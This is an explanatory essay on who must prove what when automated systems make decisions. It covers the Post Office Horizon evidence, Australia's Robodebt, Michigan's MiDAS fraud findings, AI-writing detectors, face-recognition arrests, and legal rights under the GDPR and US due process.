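Defendants may dispute everything to cause delay, which is presumably why Chakrabarti's second amendment would still have admitted evidence that nobody could reasonably challenge. But a subpostmaster who says only that the computer must be wrong may sound unreasonable. Lord Beamish said that when one subpostmaster, June Tooby, argued in court that the Capture software was at fault, the judge dismissed the idea out of hand. A defendant should therefore get basic records about a system before a judge decides whether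 her objection is reasonable.

In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a two-step procedure to the Ministry of Justice. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known errors, software changes and audit results. The court would ask for further proof only if those records were missing or gave cause for concern. A well-run organisation should have the records anyway, so the first step needn't cost much.

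Courts could ask for more as systems become more complex and more important to the case:

| Evidence | What the party relying on it might have to show |
|---|---|
| A text message that nobody disputes | Nothing more |
| A reading from an approved breathalyser | The approval and calibration records |
| An accounting shortfall as the main evidence of theft | Error logs, software changes and some separate evidence that money is missing |
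| A machine learning system's identification of a suspect | Error rates in similar conditions, and access for the defence to test it |

Requiring separate evidence that money was missing might have helped the subpostmasters most. When the Court of Appeal reviewed the 42 convictions, it asked whether each prosecution had relied on Horizon's figures without independent proof of a loss. It quashed the 39 convictions where this was the case and upheld the other three. A trial judge could have asked the same question in 2000 without understanding Horizon's code.

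## What people must prove to reverse an automated decision

Most people who dispute an automated decision never see a judge. The agency tells them its decision, which stands unless they produce evidence against it before a deadline. Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan treated very large numbers of people this way, though the agencies had little evidence of their own.

### Australia's Robodebt

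Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to look for people whose benefits it had overpaid. The system compared the income recipients reported every fortnight with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for a longer period, often a year. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt.

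Suppose, with simplified rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight. Recipients get the full benefit if they earn up to $100 a fortnight, and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar above that. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned $26,000 over the whole year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

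| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayments add up to $5,850, and a 10 percent penalty raises the debt to $6,435. The annual total was correct, so confirming it would not have helped her. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a casual security guard who accepted the tax office's figure online because it matched his income for the year. The department then told him he owed $3,777, but the debt fell to zero after he gave more detail about when he had worked.

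To disprove a debt raised under the Robodebt scheme, a person had to show how much they had earned in each fortnight. The department had set aside their original fortnightly reports, and the tax office's data didn't break earnings down by fortnight. According to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), compliance officers had previously checked the file and asked employers for exact payments. Under Robodebt, the department left recipients to provide this evidence themselves, using payslips or bank statements.

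Many people no longer had their payslips. The department was reviewing payments made up to five years earlier, and its own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. The department was supposed to accept bank statements as well, but Glenn found that staff told some people it accepted only payslips. People initially had 21 days to reply, and later 28.

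If people didn't reply, the system used the average. The department's 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. Some had never received the letters. Deanna Amato learned of her $2,754 debt when the department took her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019). The department had sent eight letters to an old address, which she had no duty to update because she no longer received benefits. After she sued, the department asked her former employer and her bank about her earnings and found that she owed $1.48.

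Sometimes the department already had the evidence it was asking for. It demanded $5,874 from a woman identified as Ms H because it assumed she had worked for one business all year. She sent in bank statements and her contract, but staff told her they could do nothing without payslips and a certificate from the employer. The department had phoned that business in December 2010 and confirmed she had left in November. In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower inside the agency says staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

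### How many of the debts were wrong

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment on a class action, Murphy (2021) put the debts that relied on averaging at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts, though some of the people may have owed something. About 202,000 other class members had debts that the department had mostly worked out from their payslips and bank statements.

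Averaging could only have been reliable for people with steady incomes, which few recipients had. According to Austaxpolicy, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that from under 3 percent to 10 percent of recipients with earnings, depending on the benefit, had a stable income over a year.

Critics at the time cited an error rate of 20 percent. Glenn objected that this was the share of people who owed nothing once they had explained the mismatch, and that it had been about the same under the old manual process. His objection was fair, but the true error rate could have been much higher, because the 20 percent left out people who never replied and people who owed less than the department claimed but still owed something. In five of the cases Glenn investigated, debts totalling $16,211 fell to $1,210 after people supplied better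 information. These people had complained to the Ombudsman, so their debts were probably more inflated than average.

Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to" the department. By that standard, a debt could count as accurate because the department had stopped collecting the information that would have disproved it. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legality, which helps explain Glenn's conclusion.

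Glenn was right that the department could reasonably ask recipients to explain a mismatch, since they often knew the answer. But if they didn't reply, the department had learned nothing new about their income. An administrative tribunal rejected averaging in about 29 decisions up to May 2017. The department neither appealed these decisions nor changed its method, and because the tribunal didn't publish them, other recipients were unlikely to find out about them.

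Amato's lawyers argued that making people disprove a debt was itself unlawful. The government conceded in November 2019 that averaging, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful, so the court never held a full hearing on the burden of proof. The government refunded about $750 million and paid $112 million in a settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the Federal Court approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, most of which appears to be debts it had to cancel or refund.

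### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and accused people of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), launched in October 2013, compared claims with employers' wage records and could also spread income over time. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* on vLex, it could flag claimants who had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 every week that quarter.

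MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question was whether they had intentionally provided false information. Some answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that claimants had ten days to respond online or 14 on paper. But the agency was reviewing claims up to six years old, and it sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. According to the court, it never sent others at all.

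Claimants lost benefits, wages and tax refunds, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency could add a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that when people challenged the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support the findings. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state admitted no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

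The state later reviewed the findings and reported an error rate of 93 percent. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, that rate applies to fraud findings that no human had reviewed, not to all claimants, so these findings had a positive predictive value of 7 percent. Even if falsely accusing someone were no worse than missing a real fraud, the agency should have wanted at least half of its accusations to be right. Human involvement helped, but not nearly enough, as the agency later reversed about 44 percent of the findings in which staff had played some part.

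Carr estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) describes a first settlement, in which the state promised claimants proper notice of accusations and time to respond. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a second settlement, worth $20 million, for people whose property the agency had seized without due process. The second settlement, which a court gave final approval in January 2024, covered about 3,000 people, fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused, though the state had separately refunded money to others.

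### Students accused of using AI

Universities use detectors to check whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. These programs look for statistical patterns, such as how predictable the words are. Turnitin, the best-known supplier, reports the percentage of a text that its software classifies as AI-written, so a score of 80 percent does not mean an 80 percent chance that the student cheated.

Turnitin has said that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of human-written documents when it counts only scores above 20 percent. Suppose a university has 40,000 students who each submit ten essays a year, and 4,000 of them use AI for every essay while the rest never do. Suppose also that the detector flags 80 percent of AI-written essays and 1 percent of human-written ones.

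| Students who use AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right | Honest students flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (10%) | 32,000 | 3,600 | 90% | About 3,400 |
| 400 (1%) | 3,200 | 3,960 | 45% | About 3,800 |

In the first case, a flag is strong evidence, and a disciplinary panel that asks only whether cheating is more likely than not could rely on it alone. But if the panel did that every time, it would punish about 3,400 honest students a year.

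The table also assumes that each honest essay has the same chance of a false flag, but some students probably write in a style that detectors often misclassify. In a 2023 Stanford study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by non-native English speakers. Those detectors are now old, but repeated errors are still a problem. If a student's natural style triggers the detector, a second or third flag adds very little evidence, though it may look damning to a panel.

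A student accused of using a chatbot has to prove that they wrote the text themselves, and the finished essay can't show this. Drafts, notes and a document's version history help, but a student who wrote in one sitting may have none, and a dishonest student can fake a version history by slowly retyping a chatbot's answer. Questioning the student about the essay is probably a better test, although it takes staff time and is hard on nervous students.

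The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. The university said these figures were substantially overstated. It dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating. Some students had to hand over their internet search histories to defend themselves. The university took six months to clear one nursing student and withheld her results in the meantime, and she believes she missed out on a job as a result. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

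Courts have looked at the evidence besides the detector's score. In early 2026 a New York judge ruled for Orion Newby, a student whom Adelphi University had disciplined over a flagged history essay. The judge found that the decision had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear his record. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to overturn a high school's punishment of a student whose project a detector had flagged. The project's version history showed that he had spent under an hour on work that took his classmates many hours, and his notes cited books that didn't exist.

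### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, even if the culprit is not in the database. Most American police departments that use it describe a match as a lead that officers should confirm before arresting anyone.

In January 2025, the Washington Post counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. Three cases reported since then (Trevis Williams in New York, Robert Dillon in Florida and Angela Lipps in Tennessee) bring the total to at least eleven. An error rate can't be calculated from this total because nobody publishes how many arrests follow matches, and innocent people who plead guilty may never be counted.

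These people had to produce an alibi, often while in jail. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 in an indecent exposure case. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data put him roughly 12 miles away, but he still spent more than two days in jail. Lipps spent more than five months in custody over bank fraud in North Dakota before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time.

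Officers often believe a match is confirmed when a witness picks the same person from a set of photographs, as happened with Trevis Williams and with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 over stolen watches. But the software chose these men because they resembled the culprit, so a witness could easily make the same mistake.

Suppose the software's top candidate is the culprit in 60 of 100 searches and a lookalike in the other 40. If witnesses pick out 80 percent of the culprits and half of the lookalikes, they confirm 48 culprits and 20 innocent people, so about 29 percent of the confirmed suspects are innocent. Suppose also that phone records would place 90 percent of the innocent suspects elsewhere, but only 2 percent of the guilty ones, perhaps because they left their phones with a friend. A confirmed suspect whose records show this has only about a 5 percent chance of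 being guilty. Checking the alibi can therefore matter far more than asking another witness.

Detroit settled with Robert Williams in 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The line-up rule matters more because officers who have a witness don't think they are relying on the software alone.

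### What appeal figures can show

A low appeal rate doesn't show that an automated system is accurate, because appealing takes time and people may not know that they can do it. Somebody with a $300 debt may sensibly pay it if fighting it would take two days off work. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, add that low-income people often can't pay for a lawyer and that free legal services have little capacity. People who received Robodebt notices also had to understand how the department had calculated a debt before they could say what was wrong with it, and the notices didn't explain the calculation.

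Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating the success rate on appeal as the system's error rate. The families suing UnitedHealth over its nH Predict program, for example, allege a 90 percent error rate because appeals of insurers' denials so often succeed. But people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a good doctor or a helpful relative. Some also win by supplying documents that the agency or insurer had never seen.

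Little can be inferred from appeals about how often denials are wrong in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older Americans, because most denials are never appealed. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of denied requests for advance approval in 2023, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the denials that were appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that is about 117 appeals and 96 reversals. The error rate would be about 10 percent if none of the other 883 denials was wrong, and about 98 percent if all of them were. These figures cover decisions by people as well as by software.

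Measuring the real error rate requires checking decisions that nobody appealed. Michigan's review did this, so its 93 percent figure is much better evidence of the error rate than a success rate on appeal would have been. An agency could learn nearly as much, at far lower cost, by investigating a few hundred randomly chosen decisions every year.

### Fraud and the cost of checking

The agencies faced real financial problems. The Government Accountability Office estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic. Michigan owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, Carr reports, and its auditor had found that the unemployment agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. Some people who don't reply to letters know they were overpaid, so an agency that could never act without a reply would be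 easy to cheat.

Checking every case by hand can also be impractical. Glenn reports that Australia's data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and that the department had the resources to investigate only about 20,000. At that rate, investigating the 866,857 cases that Robodebt originally targeted would have taken about 43 years.

But the department expected those cases to bring in $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 each. If getting pay records from an employer had cost $150, checking every case would have taken about an eighth of the money. The department could also have kept its old practice of checking the largest discrepancies and ignoring small ones. The Royal Commission thought that the 20,000 files already investigated each year had probably yielded most of the money, so the remaining cases may have been worth much less than $1,270 each. If so, checking them would have been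 harder to afford, but there would also have been less reason to pursue them.

Agencies could place the burden of proof on whoever can get the evidence more easily. A recipient may be the only person who knows why two records disagree, so it makes sense to ask her. If she can't supply the proof, the agency should use its own powers to get it. Glenn recommended something close to this in 2017. A mismatch between two records should never be enough to support an accusation of fraud, because fraud requires proof of intent.

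### What the law gives the affected person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

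Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. In the *SCHUFA* case, which the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a German credit agency calculated a woman's score and a lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Under the agency's argument, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

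The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

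An explanation like that could have exposed the flaw in Robodebt. The woman in the earlier example would have learned that the system calculated her debt as if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, and that she would have owed nothing if it had put all her earnings in the first half of the year. But Article 22 doesn't specify who must prove what when a person contests a decision, so a company could explain its method fully and still insist on payslips from five years ago.

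American law has no general equivalent, but the Constitution requires due process before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include a job or a benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state must give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, and that the hearing must suit "the capacities and circumstances" of the recipients. Sending a questionnaire to an online account the person has forgotten, with ten days to respond, falls well short of that standard.

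In 2017, a federal judge applied due process to the value-added scores that Houston's school district had used to decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores were similar to the one that led to Sarah Wysocki's dismissal. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its code secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check them. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because recalculating it could change everyone else's.

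The judge held that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He rejected their claim that using the scores at all was irrational. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The ruling therefore helps people who want to check a calculation, but not those who think a correct calculation measures the wrong thing. It also applies only to government bodies, so a private employer could have used the same scores.

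### Building in a way to object

Landau and colleagues argue that agencies should plan for objections before they choose a system. Their recommendations, which followed a workshop of officials, technology companies and advocates, include these conditions:

- Notice: people should know that an automated system was involved, how it reached the decision and what they must present to contest it.
- Reproducibility: the same inputs should give the same output when somebody challenges the decision, so the agency has to keep records of each version of the system.
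- Legal criteria: a person should be able to raise anything that matters under the law, even if the system ignores it.
- An off-ramp: the agency must be able to stop using a system that people can't effectively challenge.

Reproducibility would have helped the Houston teachers but not Robodebt's recipients, because anyone who repeated the department's division would have got the same wrong debt. The condition about legal criteria would have helped the recipients most, because the law tied benefits to actual fortnightly income and the system used an average instead.

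Landau and colleagues also suggest that agencies monitor how often people challenge decisions, since a high rate may reveal a flaw. That is sensible as long as nobody treats a low rate as reassurance. They also advise testing the objection process with real cases before launch. A small trial in which people with known incomes tried to clear false debts could have shown the Australian department how many would fail.

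Privacy International's *Accompany all algorithmic decisions with an explanation* gives examples of useful notices for workers. If an app locks a driver out because his selfie doesn't match his photo on file, the company should tell him how close the match was and how close it had to be. He should also get an immediate human review or another way to prove who he is. The review or other proof is more useful than the score, because a driver who knows he scored 78 percent when he needed 80 still can't prove that the face is his.

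The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions and making the rules behind automated systems available to independent experts. It also recommended a six-year limit on recovering old debts and a halt to recovery while a debt is in dispute, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. A halt would protect the recipient and change the department's incentives, because when the department could take a tax refund before hearing the objection, only the recipient lost money from the delay.
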